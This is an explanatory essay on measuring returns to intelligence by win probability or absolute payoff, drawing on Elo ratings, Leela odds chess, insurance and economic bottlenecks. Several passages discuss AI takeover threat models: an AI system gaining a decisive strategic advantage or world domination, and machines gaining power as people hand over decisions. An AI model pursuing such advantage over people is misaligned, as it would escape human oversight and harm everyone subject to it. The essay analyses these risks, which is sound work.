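# Win probability and absolute payoff as measures of returns to intelligence

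## The two scores and why the choice between them matters

Returns to intelligence are what an actor (a person, a firm, a state or a machine) gains from being better at the thinking a task requires. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI), war and economic growth disagree about whether these returns are large or small, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure them. Some measure how often the more capable side beats a rival, while others measure how much more wealth, territory or output it ends up with. The two measures can give very different results for the same advantage.

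Suppose one runner averages 10.00 seconds over 100 metres and a rival averages 10.10, and each runner's times vary from race to race with a standard deviation of about 0.03 seconds. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the difference between the two times has a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.042 seconds. The average gap of 0.10 seconds is about 2.4 times that, so the faster runner wins about 99% of the time. If both worked as couriers with the same difference in speed, the faster one would finish each round in 1% less time and deliver about 1% more parcels. If the standard deviation of each runner's times were 0.3 seconds instead of 0.03, the faster runner would win only about 59% of the races but would still deliver about 1% more parcels.

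Absolute payoff can also rise while win probability stays the same. Suppose two equally skilled farmers learn a better way to plan their planting, and both double their harvest. If they compete for the largest harvest in the village, each still wins half the time. The same can happen with countries. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that countries have lately doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size after both have doubled.

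### Definitions

A *capability edge* is the amount by which one actor is better than another at the thinking a task needs. (The runners' legs stand in for thinking.) *Win probability* is the chance that an actor A beats a named rival B in a contest with stated rules and resources:

W = P(A beats B, given the rules and the resources of each side).

It lies between 0 and 1, and two equal actors in a fair contest without draws each have a half. *Absolute payoff* is the gain in wealth, territory or output compared with what the actor would have had without the edge:

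G = (output with the edge) − (output without it).

Payoff is measured in units such as parcels, tonnes or dollars, and its definition sets no upper limit. The faster runner's win probability, W, is about 0.99, and the gain in payoff, G, is one extra parcel for every hundred. Each farmer is evenly matched with the neighbour, so W is 0.5, but produces much more than the farmer of the year before, so G is a whole extra harvest.

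To keep the scores apart, it helps to distinguish the *margin*, which is how much the winner wins by, from the *prize*, which is what the winner receives. The sprinter wins by a tenth of a second and would get the same medal for winning by a hundredth, whereas a courier's pay depends on the margin. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, makes the distinction in a parable about worms that argue over whether a cleverer worm would be much better off. One points out that a worm that solved mazes twice as fast might reach the rotting food first every time and get all of it. The others had expected it to get at most twice as much.

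The winner's margin can shrink towards zero while the prize stays the same size. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a government contract that goes to whichever AI model performs best on some measure. If the measure has an upper limit and all models approach it over time, the model with the most computing power behind it is still slightly ahead at any given moment, so its developer could win every contract. The paper adds, as the runners also illustrate, that where luck affects the ranking, the expected reward is what counts, and a very small lead no longer guarantees the contract.

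In a *zero-sum contest*, one side's gain is the other's loss. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that a small absolute lead can bring outsized benefits in these contests. They cite automated trading, where a slight speed advantage lets one trader exploit a tiny mispricing before the others do, as well as lawsuits and entertainers' competition for a fixed pool of attention. They also note that these markets may not be zero-sum overall, since better AI can grow the entire market. An entertainer could therefore earn more each year while losing market share to a rival.

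An edge can fall into any of four combinations. "Low" win probability here means close to even.

| | Large payoff | Small payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **High win probability** | A lawyer nearly always beats opposing counsel in disputes over large estates, and takes a share of what the client wins | The best-read regular wins the pub quiz almost every week, and the prize is a round of drinks |
| **Low win probability** | Two equally skilled farmers both double their harvest, and neither is likelier to outdo the other | A card player with a slightly better memory wins 51 hands in 100, playing for pennies |

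Both scores give the same result for the lawyer and the card player, so the choice between them matters only for the quiz and the farmers. There, two people can look at the same edge and one can report that it is enormous and the other that it is negligible, without either being wrong.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The choice of score matters because it affects what counts as a "large" return to intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass people in thinking, shows how high the stakes could be. Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other strengths big enough for its holder to bring about "complete world domination". If returns to intelligence are large, a company or state with a modest lead in AI might gain such an advantage, and so might an AI system acting on its own. If returns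 are small, the same lead might be worth a few points of market share.

People who expect large returns tend to point to contests that the smarter player always wins. Chess is the standard example. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the reader imagine playing the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who would probably win even after giving up a rook. Gwern's essay adds races won by a fraction of a second. The essay is a reply to critics who hold that the difficulty of hard problems grows so quickly with size that a smarter machine would solve only slightly larger problems and earn only slightly larger rewards. Gwern rejects the claim about rewards in particular, arguing that small advantages at a task can have large consequences when somebody else is competing for the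 same thing.

Sceptics point to kinds of work in which more intelligence adds little. A post on Windows on Theory, a blog about theoretical computer science, accepts that future AIs could surpass people at processing information, but argues that the advantage would matter much more in some fields than in others. AI would make much better chess players than kindergarten teachers, for instance. The post describes "diminishing returns" to information-processing skills, and imagines a firm run entirely by AI competing with one with AI engineers and advisers but a human chief executive. It concludes that the superiority of an AI chief executive is less obvious than it seems.

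Neither side's favourite examples refute the other side's claim. Carlsen's certain victory doesn't show how much there is to win, and the modest value of extra intelligence in a kindergarten doesn't show who would win a fight. The two firms are a better test because they compete with each other for a market. Suppose that the AI chief executive's decisions raise output by only 1%. Whether that is enough to drive the other firm out of business depends on how much luck affects the trade and how readily customers switch to a slightly better offer, neither of which is a fact about intelligence.

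Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that shows both scores. Stock traders compete by milliseconds to act on what they know. But buying a share pushes up its price, so each piece of knowledge can earn only a limited amount of money before the price reflects it. The fastest trader could win every race and still have limited gains.

Bostrom's definition does not settle which score to use, because an actor might dominate the world by defeating everyone else or by outgrowing them. Forethought treats these as separate routes, one military and one economic. The ambiguity had already come up in the online reading group on Bostrom's book recorded in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). The group discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter, diegocaleiro, thought this requirement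 too strong, because the team would not need most of the world's output if it could prevail over a small and well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase, to ten trillion dollars, would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which needs heavy investment in personnel and equipment. He expected that others would seize a rich firm's assets by force before they would let the firm start taking theirs. The commenter had moved from payoff to winning, and Christiano answered that the chance of winning depends in turn on the resources each side can use.

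A narrower definition of decisive strategic advantage favours win probability as the measure. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale counts an actor as having the advantage if it has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop. Such an actor must be able to prevail over every rival that might resist, but it need not own most of the world's wealth.

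### What has to be fixed before scoring

The claim that an actor's intelligence "wins" or "pays" has a definite meaning only if the speaker specifies the rival, each side's resources, the time allowed, the unit of payoff and the baseline.

A win probability depends on both competitors. A runner who beats one opponent in 99 races out of 100 would win only half against an equal. Discussions of superintelligence often leave the opponent vague. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can), argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive strategic advantage over competitors who have only today's AI, but none over competitors whose systems are slightly behind. The paper adds that well-resourced competitors may be able to steal the leading model, in which case the leader's opponent has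 much the same AI. For a claim about world domination, the opponent is everyone else, possibly acting together.

Resources can offset an edge in skill or multiply it. Carlsen can spare a rook, but he could not win with only his king. In international politics, the resource that matters most may be nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, notes that advantage is necessarily relative and that a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine that power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. A state could be far better than its enemy at planning a war and still be unable to do this.

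Both scores depend on how much time passes. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of an investor who does 1% better than the market every year. The difference is hardly visible after one year, but after fifty years the investor is about 64% richer than somebody who matched the market (1.01^50 ≈ 1.64). A contest may also end before slow gains have built up enough to help the side that would have received them.

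The choice of unit can turn a small payoff into a large one, or a gain into a loss. Gwern mentions shipping companies, whose profits are only a few percent of revenue. If such a company's profits are 3% of revenue and better route planning saves it another 1%, the saving is small relative to revenue but raises profits by a third. In an example from Forethought, a US government that stopped American firms from selling new technology abroad would lower the country's output but might raise its share of future world output by keeping the technology from rivals. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. That rate cannot exceed 100%, so this engineer will see less and less difference between the most expensive models and cheap ones. The other wants the agent to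 complete the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. Task length has no upper limit, so this engineer keeps benefiting from larger models.

The baseline for a payoff is what the actor would have had without the edge, which may differ from what it had before. If good weather alone would have raised a farmer's harvest by half, a doubled harvest is only a third larger than the baseline. The baseline also depends on what others do. Suppose a new method doubles the harvest of every farmer in a region, and the price of grain falls by half. Each farmer earns the same as the year before, but the method has still doubled their income relative to the baseline, because a farmer who had gone without it would have sold the old harvest at the new price, for half the income.

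## Scoring an edge by the probability of winning

Chess players have the best-developed method of measuring win probability, because they play huge numbers of games under the same rules and record the results. The method is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. If the stronger player leads by d points, that player's expected score per game is

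E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 200 points raises this to 76%, a lead of 400 to 91%, and a lead of 800 to 99%. An equivalent form of the formula is E/(1 − E) = 10^(d/400), so every 400 points multiply the ratio of the players' expected scores by ten, to 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800.

The formula can also estimate a rating from results. A newcomer who scores 76% against opponents with an average rating of 1500 has played like somebody rated about 1700, a figure chess players call a *performance rating*. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore measures a player's standing among rivals, not the quality of their play.

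For very large rating leads, statisticians estimate the odds by linking players through chains of intermediate opponents, and nobody has checked the results by experiment. Stockfish 14, a free chess program, has an estimated rating of about 3550. Its lead over an amateur rated 1100 is 2,450 points, which under the formula means odds of about 1.3 million to one. If the two actually played a million games, a software fault might be the amateur's most likely way to win one.

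### Draws and ceilings

E is not quite the same as the win probability W. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing, so

E = P(win) + ½ × P(draw).

Suppose one player wins 10% of games against a certain rival and draws the other 90%. Another player wins 55% against a different rival and loses 45%. Both have an expected score of 55%, and the formula gives both a lead of about 35 points. But the first player never loses, so they are certain to win a match that continues until somebody wins a game, while the second player wins such a match only 55% of the time. When draws are common, as they are between strong players, one player can be much more skilled than another and have only a small rating lead.

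Draws also limit what skill can achieve. A careful child can learn to draw every game of noughts and crosses, and no opponent, however intelligent, will score better than 50% against that child. Most experts expect that chess is also a draw with perfect play. If so, two near-perfect players will draw almost every game, and neither can build a rating lead over the other. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64% at any level, and a player cannot reach 64% against somebody who always draws. The best competitors in a field may therefore be nearly level because the game doesn't let a better player score higher.

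### Many rounds and many steps

Repetition can turn a small edge into a near-certain win. Suppose one side has a 52% chance of winning each round of a contest, the rounds are independent, and whoever wins more rounds wins the contest.

| Rounds | Chance that the stronger side wins the majority | Its expected lead in rounds | Lead as a share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 101 | 66% | 4 | 4% |
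| 1,001 | 90% | 40 | 4% |
| 10,001 | 99.997% | 400 | 4% |

The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n, but the typical swing due to luck grows only as √n. The ratio of the lead to the swing is about 0.04 × √n here, which is 0.4 for 101 rounds and 4 for 10,001. About 3,400 rounds are enough for a 99% chance of winning. With an edge half as large (51% per round), it takes four times as many. At 52% per round, the stronger side's expected net gain is 4% of the rounds, however many are played. If each round is worth a dollar, the stronger side will almost certainly be ahead after 10,001 rounds, by about $400.

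The calculation depends on the rounds being independent. If the weather on the first day favours one side for the whole contest, 10,001 rounds may help the better side little more than a single round would. Rivals can also learn from early defeats, which shrinks the edge. And winning most of the rounds is enough only where that decides the contest, which it doesn't in war, since an army can win most of its battles and still lose.

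A plan whose steps must all succeed has the opposite property. If it has ten independent steps and each succeeds with probability 95%, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. With fifty steps, the probability is about 8%. A less capable planner who manages each step 90% of the time completes the ten-step plan only 35% of the time. The more capable planner is much more likely to succeed but still fails about four times in ten. If that planner can retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance, the ten-step plan succeeds about 98% of the time, though whether a retry is possible depends on how much damage the first failure does.

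The side with the edge may also run out of resources before the edge has had time to work. Suppose the loser of each round hands over a chip and play continues until one side has none. A side that wins 52% of rounds and starts with a chips against b takes everything with probability

(1 − r^a) / (1 − r^(a+b)), where r = 0.48/0.52.

The stronger side's chance of winning the game depends on how many chips each side starts with, even when its edge in a single round stays the same. If both sides start with a hundred chips, the stronger side wins 99.97% of the time. If both start with ten, it wins 69% of the time. If it starts with ten against the other side's hundred, it wins 55% of the time, because a run of bad luck near the beginning often wipes it out. If it starts with one against ten, it wins only 13% of the time.

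### Chess at odds

A win rate between players with equal resources does not show how they would fare with unequal ones. Two experts who both beat a beginner in every game may differ greatly in how many pieces they could give up and still win. Chess players can measure this by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts without a queen, a rook or some other piece. The handicap at which each side scores 50% measures the stronger player's edge without the 100% limit of a win rate.

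In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that part of being smarter at chess is having to give up more pieces for an even game as the difference in ability grows. Chess players have been finding out empirically how much material an edge in thinking can replace.

An amateur rated about 1100 ran a small test of this kind against Stockfish 14. The amateur removed pieces from the program's side, and the program played at full strength.

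| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | Result for the amateur |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins, 1 loss |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| Rook | about 50 | 1 win, 1 draw, the rest losses |
| Knight | a few | all losses |

The amateur's method at queen odds was simply to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the traditional scale (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), each side normally starts with 39 points. Without its queen Stockfish had 30, so the amateur began with 30% more. Once both sides had exchanged their bishops and knights, the amateur led 27 to 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. Rook odds were much harder. A rook begins in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so the amateur played the opening with nearly equal forces. By the time the extra rook came into play, Stockfish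 had usually won back most of the difference.

The amateur concluded that superior thinking does not always beat superior resources. With equal pieces, the Elo formula put the odds against the amateur winning at about a million to one, but with an extra queen the amateur won nine games out of ten. On this view, a large enough handicap can overcome any skill gap, and a player far below master level might need only one extra piece.

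### What a program trained for odds play can do

Stockfish was a weak opponent for this test, though it is far stronger than any person at ordinary chess. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on a family of programs built for odds play from the neural-network chess program Leela Chess Zero, explains why in posts on a computer-chess forum. According to Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a program that starts a piece down and searches too deeply finds that every line loses against good play. It then picks the move that would hold out longest against another program, which may give a human opponent no difficulty. Searching longer can therefore make it play worse. Kaufman's team found that Leela did best at queen odds when it examined only about 800 positions per move, compared with about 20,000 (roughly a second of search) at knight odds.

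*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, illustrates the same difference with rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random with equal chances, but that player scores only 50% against somebody who always plays rock. A player who notices the habit scores 100%. A chess program that is a queen down has already lost against a perfect opponent, so it has much more to gain from provoking mistakes than from playing perfectly.

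Leela's developers trained it to do this. Contributors to Kaufman's thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describe the training games, in which one network always starts without the missing piece and plays against another that imitates human play. Leela thus learns which mistakes people tend to make, and a change to its search makes it account for such mistakes several moves ahead. Training a new network takes between 100,000 and 500,000 of these games. Before this training, an ordinary Leela network with adjusted settings played like a person rated about 1800 on Lichess when it gave queen odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. The developers had hoped that Leela could compete with players rated about 2400 on Lichess after giving up a knight. *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* reports that by July 2025 it was beating them overwhelmingly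 after giving up two knights.

The best human players have also lost to it, above all in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost by 8.5 to 0.5 at knight odds in January 2025, with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. In May Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players alive, won one game, drew two and lost thirteen at knight odds. Players in the world's top 50 had previously scored only 4% from 80 games, with no wins, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Kaufman suggested rook odds as a fairer test for Nakamura, who lost at those odds some weeks later by 9.5 to 4.5, with the first move in eight of the fourteen games, as Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

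More time helps people considerably. Playing Leela at knight odds, the grandmaster Awonder Liang lost six games and drew four with three minutes plus two seconds per move. In the slower games of the match, he won one and drew three. Leela Chess Zero's *leela vs gm joel benjamin* (2025) reports these results and announces a match of eight long games over three days against another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin. Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin won that match with two wins, one loss and five draws. Leela used only about a second per move, and one forum member complained that the match amounted to knight odds plus time odds of a hundred to one. Kaufman replied that in tests more time had made Leela play worse.

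Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the most careful test of rook odds at a slow pace, held at a chess club in November 2025. Players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and the organisers paid them for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed from two home computers, one of which ran up to twelve games at once. The players at rook odds had ratings from 1900 to 2463 with FIDE, the international chess federation. A rating of 2400 is roughly the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it had a computer-assessed accuracy of at least 97%, and some people who played at 90 to 92% lost.

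The tournament lets us compare Leela's results at the two speeds using the Elo formula. In blitz games at rook odds since February 2025, Leela had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50. That 75% score is equivalent to a lead of 195 points over opponents averaging 2714, for a performance rating of 2909. In the slower games in Jerusalem, it scored 71%, equivalent to a lead of 155 points over opponents averaging 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. The difference of almost 600 points is only an estimate, because Leela met different people at the two speeds and the slow event had just 31 rook-odds games. Luck alone could easily have moved the slow result by 60 points in either direction. Also, many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers who had probably improved since they earned their ratings, which would make Leela's result there look worse than it was.

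The Leela Chess Zero project uses these and other games to estimate how strong a person has to be to score 50% against its programs. The queen-for-knight estimate comes from the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela gives up | Speed | Human strength needed for an even score |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Classical | About 2600 FIDE, a strong grandmaster |
| Rook | Classical | About 2400 FIDE, an international master |
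| Two knights | Classical | About 2000 FIDE (a guess, after five games) |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | About 2800 on Lichess, where ratings run well above FIDE's |
| Queen | Blitz | Close to international master |

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could win a 30-game blitz match against Leela at queen-for-knight odds. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Even after Kaufman allowed an extra second per move, several grandmasters failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, with a blitz rating above 2700, finished ahead of it, by 20 to 14. The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz proves nothing because people make silly mistakes when they hurry, and he asks for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman accepted that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

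Leela's online record probably overstates its strength for other reasons too. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of its Lichess games at many handicaps, suggests that people who start winning consistently get bored and leave or choose a harder setting, while people who keep losing stay interested. Leela also moves fast, and its opponents tend to copy its pace and so play worse. Neither effect explains the scores in Jerusalem, where the players were competing for prizes and took their time.

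These results overturn the amateur's estimate of how much skill can make up for lost material, but not the principle that some handicap is always too large. By the Elo formula, a program that scores only 10% against somebody rated 1100 has a performance rating of about 720. At the same handicap, the trained version of Leela scores about evenly in blitz against people rated not far below 2400. If slow play lowered its performance by 600 points at queen odds, as it did at rook odds, Leela would still break even with somebody rated about 1800, and the amateur would lose nearly every game. The 1800 figure is a guess, because Leela has not played a proper series of slow games at queen odds, and the 720 figure rests on only ten games, but neither uncertainty is large enough to explain a gap of roughly 1,000 points.

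Later evidence makes the amateur's rook games look less strange. According to Leela Chess Zero, the traditional values of the pieces suit the endgame and not the starting position. Its values for the starting position are 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, where the pawn in front of the king's bishop is worth 1. If these values add up, two bishops are worth about 7, which is much closer to a queen than to a rook. The amateur's scores of 90%, 50% and 2% fall in the same order.

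Leela's improvement at odds came mostly from training on a particular kind of opponent, not from getting better at ordinary chess. The handicap a player can overcome therefore depends on knowledge of the opponent as well as general skill. This also means that a program's failure at some handicap shows only what that program could do. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen, but a program trained for those odds would probably have won most of them.

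### Positions that nobody can win

Yudkowsky and Soares call one chess player "instrumentally efficient" relative to another if the weaker player cannot foresee any of the stronger player's mistakes. Carlsen is efficient relative to nearly everybody, though not relative to Stockfish. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, an amateur does better to look for what it achieves than to assume it is a mistake. A slightly better player is not efficient in this sense, because they still make blunders that the weaker player correctly recognises. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to be in the amateur's position relative to a superintelligence, so a plan to defeat it that relies on its overlooking something obvious would be a bad one.

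Being efficient does not guarantee a win, however, because some positions are lost whatever move the player chooses. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel bases an argument on such positions in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay for The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines a machine a hundred times smarter than people at everything they do. It would never lose to them at chess with equal pieces, but with just a king and pawns it would lose to Hoel, who is not a practised player. Hoel also expects that the best human players of StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, would consistently beat the machine if it started 30 seconds late.

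Hoel argues that people tend to judge the value of intelligence from contests in which everything else is equal, and that intelligence is often not very important once other things vary. A single machine trying to conquer the world would be like a StarCraft player who starts with one worker on a map already covered with the opponent's bases. The machine would have no winning strategy to find, so its intelligence would not help it win.

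Hoel is right that such positions exist, and none of Leela's results casts doubt on the example of the king and pawns. But such positions are hard to recognise. Before Leela, most chess players would have said that a master with an extra rook and plenty of time could not lose to any program, yet in Jerusalem masters lost more often than they won. Hoel's figure of 30 seconds is an untested guess about StarCraft. The comparison between the world and a hopeless StarCraft map rests on a similar judgement about a contest nobody has seen.

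The chess analogy also assumes that resources cannot change sides. A chess player cannot recruit the opponent's bishop, but people who want power usually begin by acquiring allies, money and offices that used to serve somebody else. One reader of Hoel's essay replied that people might hand over their decisions to machines that make better ones, until they could no longer manage without the machines. The machines' initial disadvantage in resources would then shrink before any contest began, and people would be the ones who could not win.

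### Beyond the chessboard

Critics of both arguments say that chess is too small a game to represent the world. It has 64 squares, fixed rules and a limit on skill that today's programs may be close to reaching. Intelligence stops helping almost at once in noughts and crosses but keeps helping for thousands of rating points in chess. If larger games leave more room for skill, the world should leave more still, because it allows vastly more actions than a chessboard. Human skill may be near the bottom of that range. On this view, the handicaps that Leela overcomes greatly understate what a superior mind could overcome outside chess, where it could also invent new weapons, keep secrets and persuade people on the other side to defect.

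The usual reply is that chess differs from other settings in more than size. A chess player sees the whole board and the game involves no chance, so a better plan almost always leads to a better position. Elsewhere, luck and missing information reduce the advantage of a better plan. Hoel holds that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because small errors in prediction grow until numbers and position count for more than foresight. Weather forecasting is a severe example. If errors in a forecast double every two days, a forecaster who measures today's weather twice as accurately can forecast two days further ahead, and one who measures it a thousand times as accurately can forecast only about twenty days further. In a bet on the weather a year from now, these two forecasters would have practically the same chance of winning.

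Some plans avoid the problem because they do not depend on the forecast. Another of Hoel's readers remarked that a plan that works in both rain and sunshine does not require predicting next week's weather. A general who cannot know where the enemy will attack can keep a reserve that can reach any part of the front. Finding such plans also takes intelligence, but they tend to need spare resources, which the side that starts with a handicap is short of.

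Luck also matters less to an actor who can try many times. A trader with a slight advantage in judging prices can make thousands of small bets, and the calculation for 10,001 rounds applies as long as the bets are roughly independent. A conspirator with the same advantage in judging people may get only one chance to seize power. If the advantage gives a 52% chance of success on a single attempt, the conspirator's overall chance is also 52%.

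## Scoring an edge by absolute gains

Unlike win probability, absolute payoff doesn't require a rival, so it applies even to someone who works alone. Calculating it requires choosing a unit, a baseline without the edge, the people whose gains count, and the stage of the work at which to measure output.

Suppose a bakery bakes 1,000 loaves a day at a cost of $2 each and sells them for $4. Under an ordinary manager it sells 900 and throws the rest away, for a baseline profit of $1,600. A manager who is better at predicting which kinds of bread people will want sells 950, and the profit rises to $1,800. The edge raises sales by 5.6% and profit by 12.5%, while the number of loaves baked stays the same. If the bakery pays the better manager an extra $50 a day, the owner keeps $150 of the $200 gain. If 30 of the 50 extra loaves go to people who used to buy from the bakery across the street, which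 now bakes 30 fewer and loses $60 in profit, the two bakeries and the manager together gain $140.

### A ceiling on each bet

Sceptics about superintelligence often argue that returns to intelligence diminish sharply, and one of them uses insurance as an illustration. An insurer sells policies that pay $1,000,000 if a certain misfortune happens to the client, and clients will pay at most $100,000 for one. If p is the insurer's confidence that a client will not claim, and this confidence matches how often such clients really do avoid claiming, then

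expected profit = $100,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000,000.

| Confidence that no claim will come | Expected payout | Expected profit | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $0 | |
| 99% | $10,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $99,000 | $9,000 |
| 99.99% | $100 | $99,900 | $900 |

With each row, the error rate and the gain both fall to a tenth of their previous values. Even an insurer who never made a mistake could not earn more than the $100,000 the client pays, and an insurer with 99% confidence already earns 90% of that.

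The returns diminish only on a scale that treats every tenfold cut in errors as an equal step. If we measure accuracy in percentage points instead, each point is worth $10,000 all the way up to 100%, though the ceiling is the same on both scales. The first scale is better if each tenfold cut takes about the same effort, which depends on how hard forecasting is.

The table also leaves out the people the insurer turns away. The insurer profits from better forecasts by refusing bad risks, since forecasts do not make any client safer. Suppose 100 people apply and ten of them will claim. An insurer who cannot tell them apart sells to everybody, collects $10 million in premiums and pays out $10 million in claims. One who can tell them apart perfectly refuses the ten, collects $9 million from the rest and pays out nothing. But the ten would have paid $1 million in total and received $10 million,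 so their $9 million loss cancels out the insurer's $9 million gain.

All this assumes a single insurer, with nobody else competing for the same clients.

### New bets

The main reply to the insurance argument is that much smarter people find new bets, where they can now be 99% sure instead of 50%, and new uses for what they know, rather than just earning slightly more from the bets they already make. The insurer that can foresee which ten clients will have an accident might help them prevent it. Without anyone losing, it could then keep all 100 clients and collect $10 million, less the cost of prevention.

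Entering a new market can also be worth far more than predicting better in an old one. Suppose the insurer has never insured satellite launches because it could not tell which would fail. Launch companies will pay $500,000 for a policy that pays $1,000,000 if the launch fails. If the insurer is only 50% confident that a launch will succeed, it expects to break even, but at 99% it expects to make $490,000 per policy. That is over 500 times the $900 it gains per policy by going from 99.9% to 99.99% in its old market.

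The sceptic answers that the example was about accuracy in a single field, and that predicting better in one field may not help in another. An expert on house fires may know nothing about rockets. There is evidence on both sides. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists can summarise the results in a single IQ score. Yet training somebody in one skill usually does little to improve unrelated ones.

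AI users do seem to take on harder work when the models improve. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi's study of Cursor, an AI programming tool. After two stronger models came out in late 2025, users sent their AI agents 44% more messages a week, mostly for more complex tasks. This supports the reply about new bets, although a count of messages doesn't measure the value of the new tasks.

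Like the old bet, each new one has its own ceiling. The total payoff from greater intelligence therefore depends on how many new bets each improvement opens up and how large they are. We can't determine either from the insurance example.

### Bottlenecks

Economists define the marginal return to labour, land or capital as the extra output from one more unit when everything else stays the same. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking the same about intelligence. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots does not help. Similarly, being smarter may add little to a task when something else is in short supply.

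Amodei lists five things that could limit the returns:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
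- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments slow down many useful changes, such as new medicines that need clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy for each bit it erases.

A coin game shows how an unpredictable task can limit the value of knowledge. Somebody tosses 100 fair coins, then prepares another coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads among the hundred. Somebody who hasn't seen the tosses will call the new coin correctly 50% of the time. An expert who has counted the heads will be right about 54% of the time, and further thought cannot raise that rate.

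Amodei thinks most of these limits loosen over time. Researchers who lack data can design a better instrument to collect it, and biologists may learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. Intelligence would have modest effects at first and larger ones later, though physical laws would still limit it.

Amodei expects the returns to be high in biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. His reasons are that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, that many could have come years earlier, and that the successful projects were often small and poorly funded. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system,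 in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

These reasons make a fair case that ingenuity was scarce, but they don't settle how scarce. Scientists with one famous discovery get better students and more money, which would help them make a second even if they were no cleverer than their colleagues. The figure of ten also refers to discoveries, and a tenfold increase in them would bring a smaller increase in cures, at least at first, if each treatment still had to go through years of trials.

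Economists can express the idea of a bottleneck in a formula. Suppose output depends on intelligence and on one other input, such as machinery, which stays fixed. If the amount of intelligence is multiplied by A, a common model says that output is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises at the start when intelligence rises by 1%. The other parameter, σ, is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. Planes and pilots have an elasticity near zero. When σ is below 1, output can never rise beyond a certain multiple, however large A becomes. Demirer and colleagues give these limits for θ = 0.5:

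| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Most that unlimited intelligence could do to output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | Raise it by 26% |
| 0.5 | Double it |
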